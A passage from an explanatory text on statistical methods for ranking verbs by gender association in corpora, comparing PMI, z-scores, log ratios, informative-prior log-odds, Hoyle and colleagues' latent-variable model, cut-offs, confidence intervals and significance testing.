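*Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text* (Herdağdelen and Baroni, 2011) uses this score to rank everyday actions such as "become nurse" and "earn money". It puts men on the positive side, so m replaces f in the formula and p is the male share. The preprint prints the numerator as m − p, which subtracts a proportion from a count. It should be m − np, the count minus the expected count, and the accompanying text describes a normalization by the binomial expectation. Under the printed formula, every verb with at least one male subject would lean male, and "weep" would score about +21.2 for men instead of −21.2.

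Z-scores distort the ranking in favor of frequent verbs. "Say" has 57,000 male and 33,000 female subjects. Women say things at a rate only 16% higher than men, but the expected female count is 30,000 and the standard deviation is 141, so the z-score is 21.2. "Say" would therefore rank equally with "weep", for which the difference is fourfold.

Something like this probably happened in Herdağdelen and Baroni's list of the most feminine actions on British web pages. "Give birth" comes first, but "take place" is second and "find out" third, with "provide information" further down. These phrases are very common, and "take place" describes events rather than people. The program assigned each phrase to the nearest pronoun or personal name on its left, so "She said the wedding would take place" would count as a woman taking place. If a phrase is frequent, a slight gender imbalance in these errors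 is enough to give it a high z-score.

The z-score also grows with the size of the collection. If every count in the invented table doubled, PMI and the log ratio would stay the same, but the z-score of "weep" would rise from 21.2 to 30. This makes z-scores hard to compare between collections, and even between lists from the same collection. Hoyle and colleagues had about three times as many subject pairs as object pairs, so a verb with the same skew and the same share of the pairs in both lists would have a z-score about 1.7 times as high in the subject list.

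Corpus linguists have long debated this question in their work on keyness, the degree to which a word is typical of one collection compared with another. *Measuring Keyness* describes scores based on significance tests as biased toward high-frequency words, and scores based on the size of the difference as biased toward very low-frequency ones. Researchers therefore often combine a size score with a significance filter. Gabrielatos and Marchi questioned treating the statistical significance of a frequency difference as a measure of its size. Their objection applies to gendered verb lists, because readers of these lists want to know how differently a text portrays women and men. The log ratio is therefore the better score to report, and the z-score is more useful for checking whether the log ratio is based on enough sentences.

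One can also keep the log ratio and give less weight to uncertain words in any later analysis. Valentini and colleagues did this when they compared occupations' scores in Wikipedia with the share of women in those occupations in the United States. Giving more weight to the more precisely estimated occupations, instead of weighting all equally, raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.79. In a parallel test on first names that both sexes use, the same weighting lowered the correlation slightly, from 0.78 to 0.75.

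### Log-odds with an informative prior

Monroe and colleagues proposed a score that starts by assuming no difference and lets the counts argue against it. The assumption takes the form of imaginary data, which statisticians call a prior. Before looking at the real counts, the researcher gives each gender the same number of imaginary pairs, α₀, and divides them among the verbs according to how common each verb is in some background text. A verb's share of them is α. The score is then the logarithm of the odds ratio, computed from real and imaginary counts together:

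δ = ln [ (f + α) / (F + α₀ − f − α) ] − ln [ (m + α) / (M + α₀ − m − α) ]

The last step divides δ by its approximate standard error, the square root of 1/(f + α) + 1/(m + α). The result is again a z-score, which determines the ranking. The method's usual name, "log-odds with an informative prior", doesn't mention this division, so readers can easily mistake the published values for effect sizes.

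The simplest background is the collection itself. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), a study of caste and religion in stories by language models, sets each word's α to its count in all the stories combined and α₀ to the total size of the collection. In the invented table, this gives each gender 900,000 imaginary pairs, six of them with "swoon". Women then have 5 + 6 = 11 swoons in 1.2 million pairs, and men have 1 + 6 = 7 in 1.5 million. The ratio drops from 10 to just under 2. If the prior were a tenth as large, adding 0.6 imaginary swoons for each gender, the ratio would drop to about 6.

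| Imaginary pairs per gender | "swoon": ratio | "swoon": z | "weep": ratio | "weep": z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 19.6 |
| 90,000 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 18.0 |
| 900,000 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 11.5 |

(The z-scores in the top row differ a little from the binomial ones because they measure the deviation on a logarithmic scale.)

The prior shrinks the ratio for the common verb "weep" as well as the rare verb "swoon", and "swoon" stays ahead at every prior size in the table. This is because "weep" gets 150 times as many imaginary pairs as "swoon", in line with its frequency. With the larger prior, every verb's female rate becomes a blend of one quarter its own rate and three quarters the pooled rate, whether the verb is common or rare. Dividing by the standard error moves "swoon" below "weep", even without a prior. The proportions of the blend do depend on the total amount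 of text. Monroe and colleagues observed that their prior had almost no effect on topics with a great deal of partisan speech and overwhelmed the estimates for topics with little.

A background drawn from other text works differently and is closer to what Monroe and colleagues used. Dividing by the standard error had already improved their lists. Republican words now described abortion in terms of the baby and the procedure, and Democratic words in terms of the woman and the right to choose. But "the", "of" and "not" still ranked too high, so they added a prior based on Senate speeches on all topics, with 500 imaginary words per party per day. In the Republican top 20, words such as "alive", "infant" and "brutal" then replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be".

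A word like "the" is about as common in other speeches as in those on abortion, so the prior adds many imaginary uses and makes the parties' rates of use more similar. "Infant" is much rarer elsewhere, so it gets few imaginary uses and keeps most of its skew. "Swoon" would also keep most of its skew in a collection of novels if the background came from newspapers that never use the verb. With 900,000 imaginary pairs per gender and none of them for "swoon", its ratio would fall only to 6.25, and it would fall that far only because groups of different sizes get the same number of imaginary pairs. A researcher who uses this score should report the background text and the size of the prior, because both can change the list.

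Another drawback of taking the background from the collection under study is that it uses the same data twice, once to set the expectation and once to test it. Monroe and colleagues conceded that their own prior technically did so too, but nearly all of its information came from speeches on other topics. Their formula for the standard error also assumes that the real counts are much larger than the imaginary ones. When α is the verb's own total, this assumption always fails, because a verb's count with one gender cannot exceed its count with both. The z-scores in the bottom row of the table are usable for ranking but shouldn't be read as ordinary standard deviations.

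### Which baseline?

Each of these scores compares one rate with another, and the researcher has to choose the second. PMI, as computed above, compares women with women and men pooled, while the log ratio compares women with men. Monroe and colleagues give versions of their score that compare one group with all speakers and one group with another, and they use the direct comparison for the two parties. The pooled version is easier to extend to more than two groups, for instance if a researcher also wants a list for characters a text calls "they".

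When one group supplies most of the pool, a pooled baseline gives that group a lower maximum score. In the invented collection, two thirds of all pairs are male. A verb that occurs only with men is therefore at most 1.5 times as common with men as in the pool, which limits its PMI to 0.41. A verb that occurs only with women can be three times as common with women as in the pool, for a PMI of 1.10. With the overall noun totals in Hoyle and colleagues' books, the limits would be 0.39 and 1.12.

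The effect also occurs in less extreme cases. In the table, men fight at three times the rate of women, and "fight" has a PMI for men of 0.25. A verb with the opposite skew, used of women at three times the rate of men, would have a PMI for women of 0.59. A reader comparing the two lists might conclude that the text stereotypes women more strongly, when the only difference is that it mentions them less. A single cut-off for both lists, say 0.5, would admit many female verbs and no male ones.

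The log ratio avoids this by giving both verbs scores of the same size, 1.10. Someone who prefers a pooled baseline can average the male and female rates with equal weight, as if the collection contained equal amounts of text about each. Both limits then become 0.69, and both threefold verbs score 0.41.

A baseline of all nouns, including "army", "rain" and "doctor", mixes a verb's association with gender and its association with people in general. Suppose the same collection has nine million subject pairs in all. "Weep" occurs in 1,000 of them, because little except people weeps, and "fight" in 9,000, because armies, nations and dogs fight too. Against this baseline, "weep" has a PMI of 2.89 for women and 1.50 for men, and "fight" has a PMI of 0.69 for men. "Weep" now ranks above "fight" on the male list because it goes mainly with people, even though men in this text weep at a quarter of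 the rate of women. Church and Hanks's drinks list used a baseline of this kind, which suits a dictionary maker who wants to know what "drink" goes with. For gender it is misleading unless the researcher subtracts one PMI from the other, which cancels the baseline and leaves the log ratio.

The scores also depend on which pairs are counted in the totals M and F. Herdağdelen and Baroni summed only the everyday actions they had searched for, so their scores show whether an action leans male compared with other everyday actions. Subjects and objects need separate totals. If the invented collection also had 100,000 male and 100,000 female object pairs, women would make up half of the objects but only 36% of all pairs. With combined totals, a verb with equal numbers of male and female objects would then have a PMI of 0.32 for women, only because women make up a larger share of objects than of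 subjects in this text.

One verb's score can depend on another's even when the totals are correct. Suppose the collection gained 300,000 lines of dialogue, each adding a male subject of "say". The male total would rise to 900,000, and the male rate for "weep" would fall from 50 to 33 per 100,000. The rate ratio for "weep" would rise from 4 to 6, although its counts had not changed. Recomputing the scores without the few most common verbs shows how much of a list depends on them.

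## The model behind the largest-deviation lists

Every score described so far starts from two counts per verb, one for men and one for women. These counts can mislead when the mix of nouns differs between the genders. Suppose kings make up 10% of the male subjects in a collection and queens 5% of the female ones, and "reign" is the verb in 1% of the pairs for each. "Reign" then accounts for 0.1% of male pairs and 0.05% of female pairs, so each score will lean male even though kings and queens reign at the same rate. Two counts also cannot separate flattering verbs from unflattering ones. Hoyle and colleagues built a statistical model to address both problems, and their lists of largest-deviation verbs come from its estimates.

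### Background plus deviations

The basic design comes from Eisenstein, Ahmed and Xing (2011), in *Sparse Additive Generative Models of Text*. They wanted to improve topic models, programs that find themes in a collection of texts and estimate how often each word appears in each theme. The usual kind learns a full set of word frequencies for every topic, so it relearns for each one that "the" and "of" are common. Their model stores the general frequencies once, as a fixed background, and records only how each topic deviates from them.

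The deviations are on a logarithmic scale, so adding a deviation to a verb's background value multiplies the verb's rate. In the invented collection of 900,000 subject pairs used for the scores above, "weep" is the verb in 0.1% of pairs, so its background value is ln 0.001, or −6.91. A deviation of 0.69 for women raises this to −6.22, the logarithm of 0.2%, which is twice the background rate.

Several deviations can apply to the same word. For a right-wing blog post about climate change, the program adds one set of deviations for the topic and another for the perspective. Earlier models needed a hidden variable for every word to indicate whether the topic or the perspective had produced it.

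Hoyle and colleagues note that they could have used latent Dirichlet allocation, the standard topic model, and that their choice was mainly "a matter of personal taste".

### Three features for each noun

In the gender model, the deviations belong to features of nouns, namely the genderless lemma and the tags for gender and number. "Stewardesses" therefore has three features: STEWARD, female and plural. The probability of a verb, given a noun and a sentiment, is

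P(verb | noun, sentiment) ∝ exp( m + f·η )

The background m is the logarithm of the verb's overall share of pairs. The deviations η are a list of 27 values for that verb under that sentiment, one for each of the 23 lemmas, two genders and two grammatical numbers. The list f has a one for each of the noun's three features and a zero for the other 24, so f·η is the sum of the three deviations that apply. Earlier, m and f stood for male and female counts. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The program divides by the total over all verbs so that the probabilities add up to one.

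Suppose the deviations of "serve" are 1.10 for STEWARD, 0.18 for female and 0 for plural. They add up to 1.28, which makes the verb about 3.6 times as common with "stewardesses" as in the background, before the division. The job contributes a factor of about 3, which would apply equally to stewards, and gender contributes a factor of only 1.2. Similarly, the feature KING, which kings and queens share, can account for "reign", so that the model attributes none of the verb's deviation to gender.

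Each verb has only one female deviation per sentiment, which applies to queens, waitresses and aunts alike. If a text shows queens commanding more than kings but waitresses commanding less than waiters, the deviation for "command" can only be a compromise between the two. Eisenstein and colleagues handled such cases by adding deviations for particular combinations of features, which the gender model lacks. When they predicted the politics of American blogs, leaving out the combinations of topic and political side made the predictions substantially worse.

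### The hidden sentiment

The sentiment in the formula is positive, negative or neutral. Because the parsed books carry no such label, the model treats sentiment as a latent variable, one that affects the data but that nobody observed. It describes each pair as the result of choosing a noun, then a sentiment for that noun, then a verb that suits both:

P(verb, noun, sentiment) = P(verb | noun, sentiment) × P(sentiment | noun) × P(noun)

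The last factor absorbs the fact that books mention men more often. The counts record only verbs and nouns, so the program adds up the three possible sentiments to get a probability it can compare with them:

P(verb, noun) = P(verb, noun, positive) + P(verb, noun, negative) + P(verb, noun, neutral)

The counts alone cannot identify which of the three categories is positive. If the program swapped all the positive and negative values, the sum would be the same. The program could also divide the verbs by some property unrelated to sentiment, such as whether they describe movement, if that fitted the counts better.

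To prevent this, Hoyle and colleagues use posterior regularization, a penalty that ties a latent variable to outside information. For each verb, the model implies probabilities that a use of it is positive, negative or neutral. A sentiment lexicon, a list of words with ratings, supplies a second set of these probabilities. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets, which is zero when they match and grows as they differ more.

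The same five researchers made the lexicon. Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues merged six existing lists with different scales, some built from product reviews, newswire or social media (*Combining Sentiment Lexica with a Multi-View Variational Autoencoder*, 2019). Each word starts with one positive, one negative and one neutral point. Every list that includes the word adds one more point, which a small neural network divides among the three categories. If only one list includes a word and rates it as entirely positive, the word has two positive points out of four, or 50%. If all six lists rate it that way, it has seven out of nine, or 78%. The lexicon therefore gives a weaker label to a word that few lists include.

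The merged lexicon did better than any single list on eight of nine test sets when used as input to a text classifier. The test sets were modern reviews and tweets, whereas the parsed books go back to 1520. The lexicon included 64% to 81% of the words in the four collections for which the researchers report coverage. It rates words rather than sentences, so "fight" gets the same rating whether a man fights a fire or fights his wife.

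### Penalizing small deviations

With 27 features and three sentiments, each verb has 81 deviations. The noun list has only 90 word forms, so each verb has at most 90 counts from which to estimate them. A model with this many parameters and so few counts can fit chance patterns in the data, and the skew of "swoon" may be one of them.

Hoyle and colleagues therefore add an L1 penalty, which is a strength α multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of all the deviations. A deviation now has to improve the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. Small deviations don't, so the program sets them to exactly zero.

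The effect is easiest to see in a reduced version of the model that omits sentiment and has gender as its only feature. In this version, a verb keeps a positive deviation for women only if its surplus of female pairs over the expected number is greater than α as a share of all pairs. The surplus is 300 pairs for "weep", 3 for "swoon" and 3,000 for "say". The table shows the three verbs' deviations for women at the five values of α that Hoyle and colleagues used, with each verb treated separately.

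| Strength α | Surplus needed (pairs) | weep | swoon | say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 0.00001 | 9 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 90 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The penalty's main benefit is that even the weakest setting removes "swoon", which PMI ranks first. Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar effect in a collection of research papers. Rare words varied very little between topics in their model, whereas the rarest words varied most in the standard topic model, even though their counts are the least reliable.

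Like the z-score, a strong penalty favors frequent verbs. At a penalty strength of 0.001, "weep" loses its deviation and "say" keeps one, although "weep" is far more skewed. The thresholds also rise with the size of the collection. If Hoyle and colleagues computed the penalty as printed, the surplus needed with 41 million subject pairs would range from 410 to 410,000 pairs. For their document classifier, Eisenstein and colleagues used a variant that sets the penalty strength automatically.

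Hoyle and colleagues also require every deviation to be zero or more. The program adds up the sentiments before it compares the model with the counts, so without this rule a large positive deviation for "pregnant" under one sentiment could cancel a negative one under another, and neither number would mean much. They report largely the same results without the rule. With the rule, the model cannot directly represent that women do something unusually rarely; it can only leave the deviation for that verb at zero and raise others.

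### The objective as printed

The program searches for the deviations that give the best value of a single expression, called the objective:

Σ P̂(verb, noun) × ln P(verb, noun) + α‖η‖₁ + βR

P̂ is a pair's observed share of the corpus, and the sum runs over all verbs and nouns. The first part, the log-likelihood, measures fit and is higher when the model gives more probability to the pairs that occur. The second part is the L1 penalty. R is the lexicon penalty, and β sets its strength.

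The signs in the expression don't work as printed. Hoyle and colleagues say only that they "optimize" it, without saying whether they maximize or minimize it. Maximizing it would reward large deviations and disagreement with the lexicon, while minimizing it would favor the worst possible fit to the counts. They must have meant to minimize the two penalties minus the log-likelihood, and their software probably did so, since the lists broadly make sense.

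Two later versions of the model support this reading. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) applies the model to words that language models produce next to politicians' names. It states that the objective is minimized, but again prints the log-likelihood without a minus sign. The 2023 journal version includes the minus sign, but its formula uses α for the lexicon penalty and β for the L1 penalty, while its list of settings swaps them, so anyone rebuilding the model will need to check which strength goes with which penalty.

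The journal version also shows that the lexicon penalty sums over words without weighting them by frequency. A verb that occurs ten times has the same weight in this penalty as one that occurs a million times, although it hardly affects the log-likelihood. For rare verbs, the lexicon can therefore have far more influence than the counts. It can even keep a deviation above zero when the gender skew alone is too small to overcome the L1 penalty, if the deviation brings the verb closer to its rated sentiment.

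Hoyle and colleagues averaged the estimates over 40 pairs of strengths, combining the five values of α in the table with eight values of β, the powers of ten from 0.00001 to 100. Averaging avoids picking the setting with the most striking list, but it also undoes part of the penalty's effect. In the reduced example, "swoon" averages 0.18 only because of the run with no penalty. The 40 runs also include some in which β is so small that the categories may barely correspond to sentiment.

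### The ranking score and its relation to PMI

To rank verbs for one gender and one sentiment, Hoyle and colleagues use a score called τ (tau). For women and positive sentiment it is

τ(verb) ∝ exp( η for "female", under positive sentiment )

The score uses the gender deviation but not the deviations for lemma and number. The sign ∝ means that all scores in a list could be multiplied by the same constant without changing their order.

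Hoyle and colleagues' proof that the model can reproduce the PMI ranking uses a reduced version with no sentiment, no penalties and gender as the only noun feature. This version has a separate deviation for every combination of verb and gender, which is enough to match the observed shares exactly, and the best fit does match them. For women, this gives

P̂(verb | women) = exp( m + η ) / Z

where Z is the total over all verbs that makes the probabilities add up to one. Since m is the logarithm of the verb's overall share, exp(m) equals P̂(verb). Dividing both sides by P̂(verb) and taking logarithms gives

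ln [ P̂(verb | women) / P̂(verb) ] = η − ln Z

The left side is the verb's PMI for women. Z is the same for every verb, so the deviation equals PMI plus a constant, and sorting the verbs by either gives the same order.

The proof also shows why a score from the model has no fixed scale. The PMI scores for women in the invented collection are −0.85 for "fight", 0.69 for "weep" and 0.92 for "swoon". If "fight" has the lowest score of any verb, adding 0.85 to every score gives deviations of 0, 1.54 and 1.77. None of these is negative, as the model requires, and they produce exactly the same probabilities, because Z grows by the same factor as the terms it divides. But someone who read 1.54 as the logarithm of a ratio would conclude that women weep at 4.7 times the background rate, when the true figure is 2.

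### What the printed values mean

The values in the published tables are not odds ratios. If every deviation is at least zero, its exponential is at least one, but the table of verbs with female subjects includes values as low as 0.1. The values are probably averaged deviations, which would fit the captions' phrase "largest-deviation verbs", though τ multiplied by a small constant would look similar.

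The rows are also not in order of value. "Persecute" comes first among the negative verbs with female subjects, with 2.1, but three verbs below it have higher values. The highest, 2.4 for "overrun", is in the twentieth row. *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* gives no reason for the order in its text or captions. The rows may be sorted by some other quantity, such as how consistently a verb ranked high across the 40 settings. The corresponding tables in the two politician studies are sorted by value, from highest to lowest. Readers of the verb tables can't assume that the first row shows the strongest association, or that the 25 verbs shown have the 25 largest values.

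The model also measures deviations from a background that is the same for all three sentiments, so a verb can have a high value without any gender skew. Suppose a third of all pairs are positive, and a verb that suits men and women equally is positive three quarters of the time. Among positive pairs, the verb is 2.25 times as common as in the background. This corresponds to a combined deviation of about 0.81, which can appear in both the male and the female entries. The verb could then be on both lists because it is positive.

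This seems to have happened to a few verbs. "Want" has a value of 1.1 on both the male and female neutral lists for objects, and "front" has 0.5 on both neutral lists for subjects. But only eight verbs appear on the lists of both genders for the same role and sentiment, out of 75 entries for subjects and 75 for objects per gender, so gender does seem to drive most of the selection. Sentiment separates some verbs less well. For example, "escort" is on all three lists for female objects, with values of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4.

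A further ambiguity comes from giving every noun both a gender and a number. Consider two sets of deviations for one verb under one sentiment:

| | Female | Male | Singular | Plural | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Second set | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Both sets give a total of 1.2 for any female noun and 0.6 for any male one. They fit the counts and agree with the lexicon equally well, and they have the same L1 penalty, but the female value that determines the ranking is 1.0 in one and 0.8 in the other. The program could report either set, depending on details such as where its search began. The difference between the female and male values is 0.6 in both sets. This difference is the model's closest equivalent to the log ratio, and ranking by it would avoid this problem and the one with sentiment.

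Comparing values between the male and female lists is also risky because the background pools both genders. As with PMI, this holds down the values for the gender the text mentions more. The effect is stronger in the politician studies, where a ratio of about four men to every woman limits PMI to roughly 0.2 for men and 1.6 for women. In the journal version's English results, "capitalist" has a PMI of only 0.2 for men, even though it is very rare with women (−3.4), while "blonde" has a PMI of 1.7 for women.

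The fitted deviations in that study show a similar gap. The highest value for an adjective is 1.5 for men and 3.4 for women. The article notes the low male values and suggests that negative and neutral words are spread more evenly between the genders. The pooled background alone could produce much of this gap. In the verb tables from books, the highest values are also lower for men than for women, at 1.9 against 2.4 for subjects and 2.7 against 3.4 for objects.

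### Is the fuller model worth it?

The lemma and number features are probably the model's most useful addition, because they handle cases like "reign" that pooled counts get wrong. The L1 penalty also protects against rare verbs, but requiring a minimum count for each verb would give much of the same protection and be easier for readers to check. Separate lists for each sentiment make the output easier to interpret, but they mix the verb's sentiment into a score that readers take to be about gender.

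There is little evidence of how much the extra parts change the results. Hoyle and colleagues print no PMI lists from the books to compare with the model's. *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians* compared PMI with the model on the words generated for politicians and found similar patterns. That comparison tested only the penalties and the hidden sentiment, because the paper's version of the model uses gender as the only feature of a name.

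The model is considerably less transparent than a PMI or a log ratio, which anyone can recompute from the verb's two counts and the two totals. A value in the published tables depends on 40 fitted models, an outside lexicon and the behavior of a search program. The tables also omit the counts, so a reader can't tell whether the value for "overrun" is based on a few dozen sentences or many thousands. The conference page for *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language* lists a software archive, which should let readers investigate some of these questions.

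Hoyle and colleagues used a simpler procedure when they asked whether books describe one gender more positively overall. They dropped the hidden sentiment and the lexicon penalty, ranked the words by gender, and then looked up their sentiment in the lexicon. This keeps the gender and sentiment measurements separate, so a reader who disagrees with the lexicon's rating of a verb can change it without refitting the model.

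## Choosing cut-offs and testing significance

Log ratios can take any value from strongly male to strongly female, and no score marks the point at which a difference becomes a stereotype, so the researcher has to decide which verbs to show. Studies use four kinds of cut-off: a frequency floor (which drops rare verbs), a minimum score, a fixed list length, and a significance level. Many combine several. The choice can determine the findings, because readers usually see only the verbs that remain.

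### Frequency floors

Church and Hanks set out to ignore word pairs seen five times or fewer, a limit they called "simple but arbitrary". Valentini and colleagues ignored words that occurred fewer than 100 times in Wikipedia. Hoyle and colleagues state no minimum count of their own, but Goldberg and Orwant had already removed from the parsed books every fragment that occurred fewer than ten times.

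The floor should apply to a verb's total number of subjects. In the invented collection, "swoon" has six subjects, five of them women, so it passes if a verb needs more than five subjects in total but fails if it needs more than five female ones. Requiring a minimum for each gender causes a worse problem, because it removes the most skewed verbs. A rule requiring ten subjects of each gender would delete a verb with 300 male subjects and no female ones.

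Some researchers set the minimum frequency for a verb as a rate, such as ten occurrences per million words. A raw count suits gender comparisons better, because the precision of a ratio depends on how many sentences contain the verb, not on the size of the corpus. The minimum is needed mainly to remove noisy estimates, rather than to correct for drift in the score as word frequency changes. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022) found that a PMI-based score showed no clear dependence on word frequency, though it leaned slightly male at all frequencies.

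### Minimum scores

The classic minimum score of 3 also comes from Church and Hanks, who observed that word pairs scoring above it tend to be interesting and called this a "very rough rule of thumb". On their base-2 scale, a score of 3 means that two words occur together eight times as often as chance predicts. But they counted the second word anywhere in a five-word window, which gives it four positions to appear in. By their calculation, correcting for this would subtract 2 from every score. The cut-off of 3 would then become 1, or twice the chance rate.

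A cut-off of 3 would produce an empty list if applied to verbs and gender. In the invented collection, the highest possible PMI is 1.58 (base 2), for a verb used only about women. Researchers therefore can't reuse a minimum score from another study without checking the logarithm base, the baseline and the share of each gender. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, used PMI limits of 0.65 and 0.80 for the opposite purpose, to select sentences without strongly gendered words.

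A simpler rule uses the ratio of the two rates. *Help in Applying Appropriate Statistical Test and Its Interpretation* (Gries, 2010) quotes and answers a contributor to a corpus linguistics mailing list who counted a difference only if one rate was more than twice the other. "Weep", with a ratio of 4, passes this test, and so does "fight", which men do at three times the rate of women. "Say" fails, with a ratio of 1.16. But "swoon" passes most easily, with a ratio of 10 based on only six sentences.

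### Fixed list lengths

Hoyle and colleagues printed 25 verbs for each combination of gender, role and sentiment. Lists of a fixed length are easy to print and compare, but even a text in which gender made no difference would produce 25 verbs. A fixed length also doesn't show how quickly the association weakens down the list. The table shows how many of the 25 verbs printed for male or female subjects would remain if each also had to reach a minimum value.

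| Minimum value | Men, positive | Men, negative | Men, neutral | Women, positive | Women, negative | Women, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 24 | 25 | 22 | 17 |
| 1.0 | 25 | 22 | 9 | 18 | 18 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 7 | 0 | 13 | 14 | 2 |

The neutral lists shrink fastest as the minimum value rises. Six of the 25 neutral verbs for women, including "find", "fall" and "fill", have values of 0.2 or less. A minimum of 0.5 also removes "fight", "fail" and "fake" from the women's negative list, but all three have higher values on the men's negative list. A minimum of 1.5 removes "fight", "kill" and "threaten" from the men's negative list. These are three of the four verbs that Hoyle and colleagues cite to link men with violence, and the fourth, "murder", stays because its value is exactly 1.5.

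These values have no fixed scale, so no minimum is correct. The table shows only how much a reader's impression depends on printing 25 verbs rather than ten.

### Confidence intervals

A minimum score works better if the researcher also knows how precise each score is. Valentini and colleagues derived a simple way to calculate this for the difference between a word's PMI for women and its PMI for men. This difference is the log ratio, which they approximate with the logarithm of the odds ratio. Statisticians have long had a formula for the standard error of the logarithm of an odds ratio, which is its typical chance variation:

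standard error = √( 1/f + 1/m + 1/(F − f) + 1/(M − m) ) ≈ √( 1/f + 1/m )

Here f and m are again the verb's female and male counts, and F and M are the totals. Each term stands for the chance variation in one of four counts. A count of 100 typically varies by about 10, or 10%, while a count of 10,000 varies by about 100, or 1%. The two counts for all other verbs are so large that their terms hardly matter, which gives the shorter version on the right. The 95% confidence interval is then

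log ratio ± 1.96 × standard error

If the assumptions hold, intervals calculated this way contain the true value about 95% of the time. For "weep", the log ratio is 1.39 and the standard error is √(1/600 + 1/300), or 0.07, so the interval runs from 1.25 to 1.52. Converting back from logarithms gives an interval of 3.5 to 4.6 for the rate ratio.

| Verb | Male subjects | Female subjects | Rate ratio, women to men | 95% interval |
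|---|---|---|---|---|
| fight | 1,200 | 200 | 0.33 | 0.29 to 0.39 |
| weep | 300 | 600 | 4 | 3.5 to 4.6 |
| swoon | 1 | 5 | 10 | 1.2 to 86 |
| say | 57,000 | 33,000 | 1.16 | 1.14 to 1.17 |

The data on "swoon" are compatible with almost no difference and with a very large one. This interval is too narrow because the formula works poorly for very small counts, and an exact calculation gives roughly 1.1 to 470. The formula doesn't work when a count is zero.

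A cut-off based on the interval seems better than one based on the ratio alone. It keeps a verb if the end of its interval nearest to 1 still represents at least a twofold difference. "Weep" and "fight" pass. "Swoon" fails because there is too little evidence, and "say" fails because the difference is too small. This rule replaces both a frequency floor and a minimum score. Church and Hanks suggested something similar in 1990, saying that one could estimate the variance and then make statements about confidence.

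### Testing thousands of verbs

A significance test asks how often chance would produce a skew at least as large as the observed one if gender made no difference. That probability is the p-value. For "swoon", it is the chance that at least five of six subjects are women when each has a one-in-three chance of being female:

6 × (1/3)⁵ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁶ = 0.018

This is below 0.05, the usual significance level, so "swoon" would count as significant if it were the only verb in the study. But if the researcher tests 5,000 verbs, about 250 will have p-values below 0.05 even if gender affects none of them. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each verb then needs a p-value below 0.00001, and the p-value for "swoon" is far above that.

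The correction also sets an implicit minimum frequency. A verb whose subjects are all women needs at least 11 of them to reach 0.00001 in this collection, since (1/3)¹⁰ is too large. A verb whose subjects are all men needs 29, because any given subject is more likely to be male. Rare male verbs are therefore less likely to make the list than rare female ones.

Valentini and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false positives among the verbs declared significant, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of even one. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank. With 5,000 verbs and a level of 0.05, the limit is 0.00001 for the first verb, 0.00002 for the second and so on. "Swoon" could pass if about 1,800 of the verbs had p-values as low as its own. The same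 six sentences can therefore make a verb significant in one collection but not in another, depending on how many other verbs are skewed.

### When almost every difference is significant

In large collections the problem is the reverse. Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, argued that people never choose words at random, so the assumption of no relationship is always false, and enough data will show it. He compared this to asking whether shoppers who buy cat food are more or less likely to buy shoe polish. A thousand shopping trips would probably show no link, but a billion probably would, because the weather, the day of the week or the shopper's income will slightly affect both purchases.

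The parsed books are in that range, with 41 million subject pairs, about 46 times as many as the invented collection. A verb with the same share of pairs as "weep" would have about 41,000 subjects, and a 2% difference between women's and men's rates would be significant at the 0.05 level. For a verb as common as "say", 0.2% would be enough. The Bonferroni correction for 5,000 verbs raises these figures only to about 5% and 0.5%. Even a 5% higher rate for women is too small a difference to call a verb stereotypically female.

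In the mailing-list exchange, Gries defended p-values, arguing that they sometimes work exactly as intended after correction for multiple testing. That may be true for collections of moderate size. In billions of words, whether a result is significant depends mostly on how common the verb is, so the judgment has to be based on the size of the difference.

### Verbs cluster in documents

The intervals and p-values so far treat each verb–noun pair as an independent draw. But a heroine who weeps on page 10 is more likely to weep again on page 200, so the two pairs are not independent evidence about how books portray women.

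Kilgarriff's experiment shows that word counts can differ "significantly" between two sets of texts that differ only by chance. He randomly divided 820 long texts from the written part of the British National Corpus into two halves and tested whether each word was equally common in both. The test measures how far each count departs from the expected one. If words fell into the halves independently, this measure would average 0.5. It averaged 18.76 for the ten most common words, and its average stayed above the significance threshold in every frequency band down to about the 10,000th word.

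Kilgarriff divided the texts at random, so there was no systematic difference to find. The test failed because it assumed that words occur independently, but words in the same text are related. The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Kilgarriff's, which was that hypothesis tests are rarely useful for large corpora.

Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues confirmed this in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (2016), using fiction from the same corpus. They repeatedly assigned texts at random to two groups of 200 and compared the frequencies of 3,302 words between the groups. A sound test should give a p-value below 0.05 in about 5% of such comparisons, below 0.10 in about 10%, and so on. The p-values of the usual chi-squared test departed from this pattern for 57.6% of the words, compared with 3.6% for two tests that treat each text as one observation. When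 the researchers randomly assigned individual words to the groups instead of whole texts, the chi-squared test no longer gave p-values that were too low.

The name "Matilda" occurs 408 times in novels by men and 169 times in novels by women, and the chi-squared test gives a p-value below 0.0001. But all 408 uses by men come from a single book, and a test that accounts for this gives a p-value of 0.78. Some researchers who study phrases require an item to occur in at least three to five texts, but "Matilda" would pass that rule because it occurs in five.

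The remedy is to resample whole documents, a method called bootstrapping. For a verb list, it works like this:

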